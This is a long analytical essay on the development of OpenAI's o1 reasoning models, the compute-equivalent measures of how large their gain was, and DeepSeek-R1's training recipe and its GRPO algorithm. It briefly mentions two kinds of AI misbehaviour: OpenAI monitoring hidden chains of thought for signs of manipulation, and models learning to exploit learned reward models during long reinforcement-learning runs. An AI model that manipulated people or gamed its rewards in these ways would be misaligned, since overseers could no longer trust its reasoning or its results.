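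Even someone who knew about the Strawberry models could underestimate them. Brown describes a former colleague who thought OpenAI was making too much of them and left for a competing laboratory before the launch. When OpenAI announced o1, people at that laboratory took it very seriously and, in Brown's account, changed their whole research agenda. The former colleague reconsidered only after seeing this reaction. The story is second-hand and Brown names neither the person nor the laboratory, but if it is accurate, the laboratory employed someone who knew of the method, yet did not pursue it until OpenAI published results.

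The rest of the work was largely engineering. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that academics who join OpenAI may be surprised by how many of its problems are engineering problems, since it runs new algorithms on new systems at a scale nobody has tried. Brown compared the task to going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and then GPT-4, when it was clear early on that larger models would do better but building them still took years.

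For the research on reasoning alone, OpenAI's published credits list 21 foundational contributors, 47 core contributors and about 90 others, besides the leadership. Several had written papers discussed in the previous section, among them Karl Cobbe (verifiers), Lightman, and Jason Wei (chain-of-thought prompting, at Google). The list is consistent with OpenAI having built o1 by bringing together existing methods and people who knew them.

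Better base models also helped. Brown thinks the same training would have achieved almost nothing on GPT-2. But he disagreed when the interviewers suggested that stronger base models might be the whole explanation, and he credited OpenAI with recognising early evidence and investing heavily in response.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

In its launch post for o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to use a chain of thought productively, and that this training needed relatively little data. According to the post, the model learned to correct mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when one failed. The post also included a few complete chains of thought. In one, the model tries to decode a cipher with anagrams and letter substitutions before it notices that averaging the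 alphabet positions of each pair of letters gives one letter of the message.

OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, the reward, the training problems, the network's size or the amount of compute. Jerry Tworek, who led the research, told The Verge that OpenAI had used "a completely new optimization algorithm" and a dataset made for the purpose, according to Futurism, but the launch post describes neither. OpenAI disclosed slightly more about o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model released alongside o1-preview. The team had increased the share of reasoning data in pretraining and then applied the same reinforcement learning.

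Users could not see the raw chains of thought either, only a summary written by a model. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the chains for signs of problems such as manipulation, which meant not training them to look acceptable, and it did not want to show users unfiltered text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Brown compared the decision to keeping a model's weights private. The comparison makes sense, because a rival with many raw chains could train its own model on them and skip much of the work of finding out how to produce them.

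Outsiders had so little information that they disagreed about what OpenAI had built. Willison described o1 as a specialised extension of step-by-step prompting. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* described it as performing online search for the user. A laboratory trying to copy o1 would have spent its first months on quite different work depending on which description it believed.

### The two curves

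The launch post's most influential disclosure was a pair of scatter plots. They show o1's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high-school students, with one attempt per problem. One plot shows how accuracy changes with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other with test-time compute. Accuracy rises fairly steadily in both plots, whose horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of compute.

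A straight line on such axes means that accuracy $A$ depends on compute $C$ as

$$A = a + b\log_{10} C,$$

where $b$ is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. The gain from one more unit of compute is

$$\frac{dA}{dC}=\frac{b}{C\ln 10},$$

which shrinks as $C$ grows. Suppose that $b$ is 15 points, a figure invented for illustration. Going from 30 to 60 per cent then takes a hundred times as much compute, and reaching 75 per cent takes ten times as much again. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the line must also flatten eventually.

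This is a good trade while $C$ is small. If the reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase it a hundredfold before it uses as much as pretraining did. A steady slope also lets a company estimate what a larger run will achieve before paying for it. Brown said that this second dimension for scaling was "so far pretty untapped", and he considered that more important than anything o1-preview could do at the time. But OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axes, so nobody outside the company could work out $b$ or how much compute another ten points would take.

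The plots show accuracy rising smoothly with compute, which some people take as evidence that progress was smooth. But accuracy can still rise quickly over time if a company increases its compute a thousandfold within a year, and what customers see depends on when the company releases a model. The plots also begin after the method had started to work, so they don't show how far ahead of older methods it already was. Somebody on Yudkowsky's side of the debate could reasonably say that finding a method that scaled this way was the lump.

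### The launch results

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time. Codeforces is a programming contest site that rates competitors on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
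| Codeforces, Elo rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

(The text of the same post gives GPT-4o 12 per cent on the AIME, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

These scores were startling in 2024, though later models have scored far higher. OpenAI also had experts with PhDs answer the GPQA questions, and o1 outscored them. The company cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than someone with a PhD in every respect.

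Some of the gap comes from the compute used while answering, since OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum test-time compute setting unless it stated otherwise. But more attempts would not have closed the gap for GPT-4o, which lacked o1's training. A majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only about four points, while o1 reached 74.4 per cent with a single attempt.

Selecting among many answers could still improve the model's results considerably. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for high-school students, under the same conditions as the human contestants. It scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. The system generated many candidate programs for each problem and picked 50 to submit. Random picks would have scored 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection,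 the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold.

The improvement was also uneven. On the GPQA questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and under 8 in biology. People who compared anonymous answers preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. Brown recalled that people at OpenAI debated before the launch whether the public would be disappointed that o1 was not better at everything. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison (2024) quoted three days after the launch, compared working with o1 to advising a mediocre graduate student, and said earlier models were closer to an incompetent one. That is a real improvement, but a smaller one than the AIME scores suggest, and it needs to be compared with ordinary progress over the same period.

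### A jump or a climb

From outside OpenAI, the test results suggest a jump. GPT-4o solved about one AIME problem in ten. On the same day in September, OpenAI released a model that solved more than four in ten and announced another that solved more than seven, and it attributed the improvement to one training method. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, later recalled that expectations of very early transformative AI spread through the field in early 2025, after o1 and o3, then receded in the second half of that year.

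The public versions did come in stages. o1-preview, which OpenAI called an early version of o1, already had a little over half of o1's advantage over GPT-4o on the AIME and Codeforces, and 85 per cent of it on GPQA. The full o1 followed in early December 2024. OpenAI announced o3 later that month and released it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that more compute for reinforcement learning had continued to improve performance. According to the episode notes for The MAD Podcast's interview with Tworek, *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), o1 was a technical demonstration good at puzzles, and the shift to using tools came with o3. Had OpenAI released a model every two months from the end of 2023, the public might have seen a steep climb and no single jump. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company has not published dated scores for its internal models.

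The researchers' own accounts describe both a sudden insight and gradual progress, sometimes in the same interview. Lightman described an "aha moment" and Brown a big moment when the way forward became clear. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, names Transformers, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning as the three foundations for artificial general intelligence, a view that credits progress to a few large breakthroughs. But Brown also said in 2024 that o1 was not "an overnight thing" and that much of the research behind it had failed. By 2025 he was calling the discovery gradual in many ways, with early signs of life, then better ones, and then conclusive ones.

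These accounts are compatible if the jump was mainly in the researchers' confidence. Lightman reports that the new model beat the specialised systems but does not say by how much. Even a modest lead would have been enough to change minds, because the method was simple and could still be scaled up. People also tend to remember turning points when they look back on a success they took part in, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in presenting o1 as a new paradigm.

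In an August 2025 account of the project, TechCrunch judged that the separate techniques were not new but that OpenAI's combination of them was. Papers published before o1 support the claim that the techniques already existed. Whether the combination was new is harder to check while the recipe remains secret. Tworek's remark about a completely new algorithm, if taken literally, counts against the claim that the techniques were not new. But DeepSeek later trained a comparable model with GRPO, which was already public, so a new algorithm was probably not essential.

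The available evidence suggests that one method did produce an unusually fast improvement, but turning the 2023 result into a product took ten or eleven months of costly work. That interval also complicates the test of exclusivity, because a lead counted from the release of o1-preview omits the months when OpenAI knew the method worked and its competitors, even those who had read the leaks, did not.

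## How large the gain was, measured against ordinary progress

The gain from the first reasoning models equaled about a year of ordinary progress, though it ranges from about six months to a little over two years across reasonable measures. Progress then became faster, and by mid-2026 this faster trend had probably added more to the best scores than the initial jump had. It is less clear how much of the trend came from reasoning training, because AI companies changed several things at once and models without such training seem to have started improving faster in the spring of 2024.

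### The gain in units of pretraining compute

In OpenAI's launch results, o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o in mathematics and science, but percentage points on a test do not translate directly into years of progress. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, measured the gain in terms of pretraining compute, because increasing it had reliably raised test scores. The group estimated how many times more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. This factor is called the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

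For each test, the group fitted an S-shaped curve $f$ to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models, so that $f(C)$ is the score to expect from a model with pretraining compute $C$. Reading the curve backwards from o1's score $s_{\text{o1}}$ gives the compute that a GPT model would need for that score. Dividing by GPT-4o's compute gives the gain:

$$\text{CEG}=\frac{f^{-1}(s_{\text{o1}})}{C_{\text{GPT-4o}}}.$$

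On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was a factor of about 9. OpenAI probably used less than 20 per cent more training compute for o1 than for GPT-4o, so almost all of the gain came from greater efficiency. The group repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests and for o3, and also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its reasoning successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 (no gain) to 100, with a central value of around 10.

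Users can switch Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off, which helps to separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking for longer. The two contributed about equally. Their effects multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2 from each. The gain from longer thinking requires more compute with each use, because extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. A different limit on thinking would have given a different split.

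Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. They rest on few models, and nobody outside the companies knows which base model each reasoning model came from. One known bias makes the gain look too small, because newer GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, and the curve plots all of their improvement against compute alone. Without better methods, scores would have risen more slowly with compute, and matching o1 would have taken more than nine times as much compute. A very large gain is also hypothetical, because there is not enough text for a pretraining run a hundred times the size of the largest ones.

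The gain was fairly broad. About 10 per cent of the benchmarks in the group's collection showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models were hardly better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. They did improve on a visual test of physical intuition and on a test of open-ended, creative answers, so the gains extended beyond mathematics. But most benchmarks consist of closed questions with easily marked answers, the kind that suits reasoning models best.

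A factor of ten also has precedent. Epoch AI's 2026 review of software progress lists an earlier estimate that individual improvements made after pretraining usually raised performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute would. Many of those improvements helped only with a narrow set of tasks, so reasoning training is more unusual for the range of tasks it improves than for the size of the gain.

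### From a factor of ten to years

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability every year. If they reduce it by a factor of $g$ a year, a gain of $G$ is worth

$$T=\frac{\ln G}{\ln g}$$

years of that progress. The review lists several estimates of $g$, beginning with a widely used one of 3 from 2024. At that rate, a tenfold gain is worth 2.1 years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent estimate of $g$, about 6, which makes the gain worth 1.3 years. The paper treats a model's capability as $k\ln F+b$, where $F$ is its training compute and $b$ is the quality of its algorithms and data. It estimates $k$ from families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in compute but share a training recipe. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, $b$ rose by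 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on which Llama family is used to estimate $k$, and the plausible values of $g$ run from 1 to 50. At 50, a tenfold gain takes seven months.

The review's best guess is that software progress is now about tenfold a year, which would make the gain worth about a year of progress. But that guess includes improvements made after pretraining, and reasoning training is one of the largest of those, so using it as the ordinary rate would partly compare o1's gain with itself.

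All these rates also leave out the growth of training compute. A customer who compares this year's best model with last year's sees the effects of both better software and more compute. Suppose that software improves sixfold a year and, purely for illustration, that companies use four times as much compute each year. Models then improve by a factor of 24 a year, and a tenfold gain equals about nine months of progress. The number of years a gain represents therefore depends on whether "ordinary progress" means better methods alone or everything that makes new models better.

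### The gain on a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures everything together. It is a single score for general ability, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. Individual benchmarks are useful only for a short time, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 per cent. The index joins them by using models that have taken several tests. It assumes that a model $m$ with capability $C_m$ scores

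$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

on a benchmark $b$ of difficulty $D_b$, where $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If $\alpha_b=1$, a model one unit better scores 73 per cent and a model two units better scores 88. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150.

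That version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was the best model before o1-preview, which scored 135.8. In an analysis of data from September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace of the best non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. The difference of 5.8 points is therefore worth about a year. The figure changes with the model and the baseline:

| Comparison | Difference in ECI points | Time at 6 points a year |
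|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.8 | 12 months |
| o1-preview and the non-reasoning trend on its release date | 3.2 | 6 months |
| o1-mini and the non-reasoning trend on its release date | 4.0 | 8 months |
| Full o1 and the non-reasoning trend on its release date | 8.4 | 17 months |

The trend is arguably the fairer baseline for o1-preview, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost three months old when o1-preview came out and was itself slightly below the trend. The full o1 shows what the method could do once OpenAI had finished the model.

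Ordinary training did catch up with o1-preview. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 137.6, which is above both o1-preview and o1-mini, released five and a half months earlier. The margins of error overlap, but conventional models seem to have closed the lead in half a year, so it does not look like years of progress. But by then the full o1 already scored five points higher than GPT-4.5.

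The same data can be used for a version of Hanson's locomotive test, which measures how much of the total improvement came from the biggest jumps. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record score rose by 36.3 points. The two largest steps were o1-mini's 6.6 points in September 2024 and o1's 6.0 points that December. Together they made up 35 per cent of the improvement, and no other step was larger than 3.2 points. This is a larger share than Hanson described for locomotives. But the period begins just after another big step. In an older Epoch AI series that goes back further, GPT-4 scored 7.2 points above GPT-3.5, the record holder from a year earlier. By this measure, o1 was about as large a step as GPT-4. Step sizes also depend on how often companies release models.

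### A jump and a steeper trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by comparing eight curves on four measures of ability. One curve was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The others bent upwards, the most extreme being a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so the researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date and checked how well it predicted the next six months. They then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

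The three measures were the ECI, an index of mathematics tests, and the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model is expected to complete half the time. The two separate lines predicted these measures best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the bending curves predicted almost as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

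The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. It tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools. The researchers suggest that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. They also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect.

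A jump and a change of slope are different kinds of lump. If a method adds $J$ points at once and raises the pace from $v_0$ to $v_1$ points a year, then after $\tau$ years a developer that uses it is

$$J+(v_1-v_0)\,\tau$$

points ahead of where it would have been. In the September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other line and rises by 14 points a year instead of 6. The extra slope matches the jump after seven months. By June 2026 it accounts for about three quarters of a total advantage of nearly 19 points.

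A pure jump happens once, and a rival that copies the method gets the whole benefit. A steeper slope means that the method keeps producing gains, but through a series of further models, each of which takes compute, data and engineering. Progress after the initial idea can then come in small steps. Hanson and Yudkowsky could both find support in this, Yudkowsky because one method changed the pace for everyone and Hanson because most of the later gain came in small steps.

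The calculation assumes that models without reasoning training would have kept improving by 6 points a year, which nobody could observe. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the two series overlap for less than six months. Comparing them is in effect comparing an earlier period with a later one. Anything else that improved after 2024, such as data or chips, also raises the series for reasoning models.

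### A bend in spring 2024

Several analyses date the acceleration to before o1-preview's release in September 2024. Ho and colleagues found that progress became almost twice as fast in April 2024. In Epoch AI's older series, the change falls on 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 per cent interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so even its latest date is before the release. If these dates are right, reasoning models cannot have started the acceleration.

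The evidence for a break at any particular date is fairly weak, though. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data without any acceleration, it still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. The older series also used two lines that had to meet at the break, so the fit could not show a jump. The two separate lines from the September 2026 data, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. Forcing the lines to meet can therefore make a jump in September 2024 followed by faster progress look like a gentle bend that spring.

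This does not remove the objection, because non-reasoning models also sped up. Their best score rose only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then 10 points in the next eleven months or less, up to GPT-4.5. At the later pace of about 11 points a year, rather than the average of 6 over the whole period, o1-preview's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals six months of progress instead of twelve. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the speedup may be smaller than it looks. Some of the later models may also have learned from reasoning models' outputs, as DeepSeek-V3 partly did. Even so, it seems likely that progress had picked up before the public saw o1, and that something besides long chains of thought contributed.

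Epoch AI found a later breakpoint in METR's time horizons. The best fit was October 2024, just after o1-preview, with progress 40 per cent faster from then on. METR (2026) reports that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. But the estimated pace depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced some tasks and added others, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because GPT-4's estimated horizon fell and those of recent models rose.

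Another rough estimate from the same measure puts the first jump at eight months of progress at the long-run pace. METR's original tests measured GPT-4o's horizon at about 9 minutes and o1-preview's at about 22, a gain of 1.3 doublings.

### What the scores can and cannot separate

The comparisons above assume that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says the scale is linear in theory, so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*, arguing that the spacing of the scores depends on the S-shaped curve the index assumes for every benchmark, and that another curve could fit about as well but space the models differently. IQ scales have the same problem, since nobody knows whether going from 85 to 100 is the same improvement as going from 130 to 145.

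Lewis also suggests that a change in benchmarks could explain the 2024 break. Benchmarks published since then concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and they separate strong from weak models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the index does not fully correct for this, steady progress will seem to speed up when the new benchmarks are added. METR joined a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and models began to move from the first set to the second at about the same time. The two measures might therefore agree only because both changed tests at that point. WeirdML, a single test with no such join, showed no acceleration. Lewis considers this explanation consistent with the data but far from proven.

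This criticism does not affect some of the comparisons. The finding that a conventional model overtook o1-preview after five and a half months depends only on the order of the scores and their dates. The ratio of 14 points a year to 6 and the conversions in the table require points to be the same size across the scale. The evidence about the initial gain is therefore somewhat firmer than the evidence that the pace then more than doubled.

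The acceleration may also be limited to tasks that a computer can check. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where developers can use verifiable rewards and have concentrated their efforts. Few benchmarks cover work that is hard to grade, so it is hard to tell a general acceleration from a narrow one in these data. A gain confined to programming and mathematics could still matter a great deal for takeoff, which depends on AI doing research, but it would not show that one method had improved AI at everything.

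It is also hard to tell which part of the new approach produced the gain. Epoch AI notes that three changes came within a few months of each other: more test-time compute, more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and models that write out long reasoning before they answer. One comparison suggests that the written reasoning matters a lot. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measures how well models do when they must answer without a chain of thought. Under that restriction, the models' time horizon doubles every 373 days, against 182 days in METR's original study, where models could reason in writing. The two trends separate after GPT-4. However, the studies used different tasks, and the interval around 373 days runs from 167 to 691. The comparison also does not separate the effect of a chain of thought learned through reinforcement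 learning from the effect of one produced by a prompt.

### A few large changes or better data

Calling a tenfold gain a lump assumes that the progress around it was smoother. Two analyses from 2026 question that. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the basic learning algorithm has changed little since researchers adopted the Transformer, except for a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. He puts all other improvements to the algorithm since 2018 at less than tenfold in total, or roughly 30 per cent a year. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better training data, including distillation, and to fitting the software to new hardware.

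Byrnes puts reasoning training in a separate group of changes that he doesn't think can really be expressed as efficiency. If he is right, the compute-equivalent gain is a useful summary of test scores but not a measure of how much extra pretraining compute could replace reasoning training, because pretraining a larger GPT-4o might never have produced the same behaviour.

Epoch AI's software review reaches a similar view of the past, based on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern Transformer with the LSTM, the network design that preceded it. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6 times at $10^{15}$ operations of training compute to 26 times at $3\times10^{16}$. Extrapolated to $10^{23}$ operations, the advantage exceeds 20,000 times, and most of that comes from the Transformer itself and the 2022 correction. The exact figure is unreliable because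 the extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. Still, the result casts doubt on Epoch's 2025 suggestion that reasoning training was plausibly a bigger gain than the Transformer.

The experiments also show how a large idea can look like gradual progress. If an idea becomes more useful as companies use more compute, its benefits will be spread over many years, and measured efficiency will improve steadily even if nobody invents anything new. Some of the "ordinary" threefold or sixfold yearly gain may be the delayed benefit of earlier large ideas. Reasoning training, which needs a strong base model, could work the same way. Part of the steeper trend after o1 would then come from applying one idea at a growing scale.

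Byrnes disagrees with Hanson about takeoff. He argues that if researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency an approach allows, a new approach will not need decades of small improvements to become powerful. He expects some future approach to replace language models and thinks the takeoff after it would be sudden, though he considers the history of language models only weak evidence for this.

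If better data drove the progress, that would favour an account based on many small gains rather than one decisive insight. In its review, Epoch AI thinks data probably explains the most recent progress better than scaling old ideas does, because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. Each new environment adds a little, and any company with enough money can buy or build more. Reasoning training made these environments much more valuable, but companies still had to produce them one by one.

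## DeepSeek-R1: the published recipe and the dispute over its independence

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, about four months after o1-preview, and published the model's weights and a paper on how it trained them. The method applies simple reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to a strong base model that has room to write long chains of thought. DeepSeek probably worked out most of the recipe itself, but it released its results after OpenAI had shown that such training worked. OpenAI and US officials allege that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and the public evidence does not settle whether it did so for R1.

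### R1-Zero, trained without worked examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. R1-Zero was an experiment in using reinforcement learning alone, and R1 is the product DeepSeek developed from it. Both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This base model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, because each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts.

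Developers normally fine-tune a base model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped this step for R1-Zero because they suspected human examples would restrict the model. People who write out a solution usually omit the checking and second thoughts that a long chain of thought needs.

A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek had to present each question in a form that an answer would naturally follow. Its short template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks about a problem and then answers it, with one pair of markers around the reasoning and another around the answer. The template gives no advice on how to reason. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) calls this a clever solution, since base models tend to ramble without stopping. It says the template would probably fail on older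 base models, whose pretraining text contained few examples of instructions and responses.

The reward adds two equally weighted scores. The accuracy score is a verifiable reward, based on whether the final answer is correct in mathematics and whether the code passes tests in programming. The format score depends on whether the model put its reasoning between the markers. DeepSeek didn't use a learned reward model for R1-Zero because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs. It also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

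### The GRPO algorithm

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had published in February 2024. For each question $q$, the model writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_G$, which receive the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each answer then gets an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

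Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}\approx 0.433$. The correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx 1.73$, and each wrong answer has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433\approx -0.58$. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers also earn a format score of 1, the rewards become 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages stay the same.

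If a share $p$ of the group's answers is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Correct answers therefore get a larger advantage when they are rarer. A single correct answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87. When all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, the rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from the question. R1-Zero started with a success rate of 15.6 per cent on the AIME. At that rate, 93 per cent of groups of 16 would contain at least one correct answer if all the questions were equally hard.

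The algorithm looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)\right],$$

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid q)},\qquad D_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid q)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid q)}-1.$$

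The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and over the groups of answers to them.
- $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid q)$ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer $y_i$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid q)$ is the same probability for the slightly older version that wrote it.
- $\rho_i$ is the ratio of the two. It starts at 1 and rises as the answer becomes more probable.
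- $\operatorname{clip}$ keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a number the researchers choose.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy of the model. $D_i$ is zero when the model and the reference give the answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.
- $\beta$ sets how heavily to penalise that difference. DeepSeek used 0.001.

Clipping limits how much the model changes in response to one batch. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, raising a correct answer's probability beyond 1.2 times what it was when the model wrote it does not improve the objective any further. DeepSeek needed a limit like this because it generated 8,192 answers at a time and then made 16 updates with them, so the later updates used answers from an outdated version of the model. The penalty for drifting from the reference model was looser than it sounds, because DeepSeek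 replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

The earlier method, STaR, fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, so wrong answers had no effect on the weights. GRPO learns from both correct and wrong answers. It also does without the large network that the standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. That prediction is very hard when the model may later discard what it has written so far.

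GRPO was convenient, but probably not essential. DeepSeek compared it with PPO, an algorithm from 2017, on a 16-billion-parameter model. The results are in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its default value, but came close after careful tuning. A laboratory without GRPO could therefore have made the method work with PPO, though it would have cost more.

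### What the R1-Zero run produced

At each step, DeepSeek took 32 questions, had the model write 16 answers to each, and updated the weights once. The run lasted 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million answers. That is fewer than in DeepSeekMath, where one pass over the questions produced about nine million. But the new model was almost a hundred times larger, and the limit on the length of an answer had risen from 1,024 tokens to 32,768. DeepSeek also made far more updates than was usual in open research. Interconnects contrasts its thousands of steps with the few hundred normally used for Tülu 3, a family of open models.

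On AIME 2024, average accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. Accuracy on the easier levels of the MATH problems quickly reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 per cent over the training run.

The answers also grew longer, without any reward for length. DeepSeek found that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. In one example, an intermediate version of the model interrupts its algebra, writes that this is an "aha moment", and starts again. Guo and colleagues write that it was an aha moment for them too.

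The model may not have developed this behaviour from scratch. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code with the reasoning written out, and DeepSeek says this exposure let it generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Later experiments examined how much of a reasoning model's ability was already in the base model.

Accuracy also rose unevenly. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped, probably because the old limit had been cutting off some long answers before they reached a result. The model also started using "wait" much more often at about the same time, which may have the same cause. DeepSeek had changed only the length limit, though someone who saw only the scores might have suspected a new idea.

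### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was not much use as a product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was poor at writing and at following instructions. DeepSeek added four stages to fix this:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought. According to the *Nature* supplement, these came from R1-Zero, and DeepSeek kept those with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, and a language model used their versions as examples for rewriting more.
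2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems again, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but users found the results easier to read.
3. It had the model from the second stage write new solutions, kept about 600,000 correct ones, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks. It then fine-tuned the base model on all of them, to combine reasoning with general abilities.
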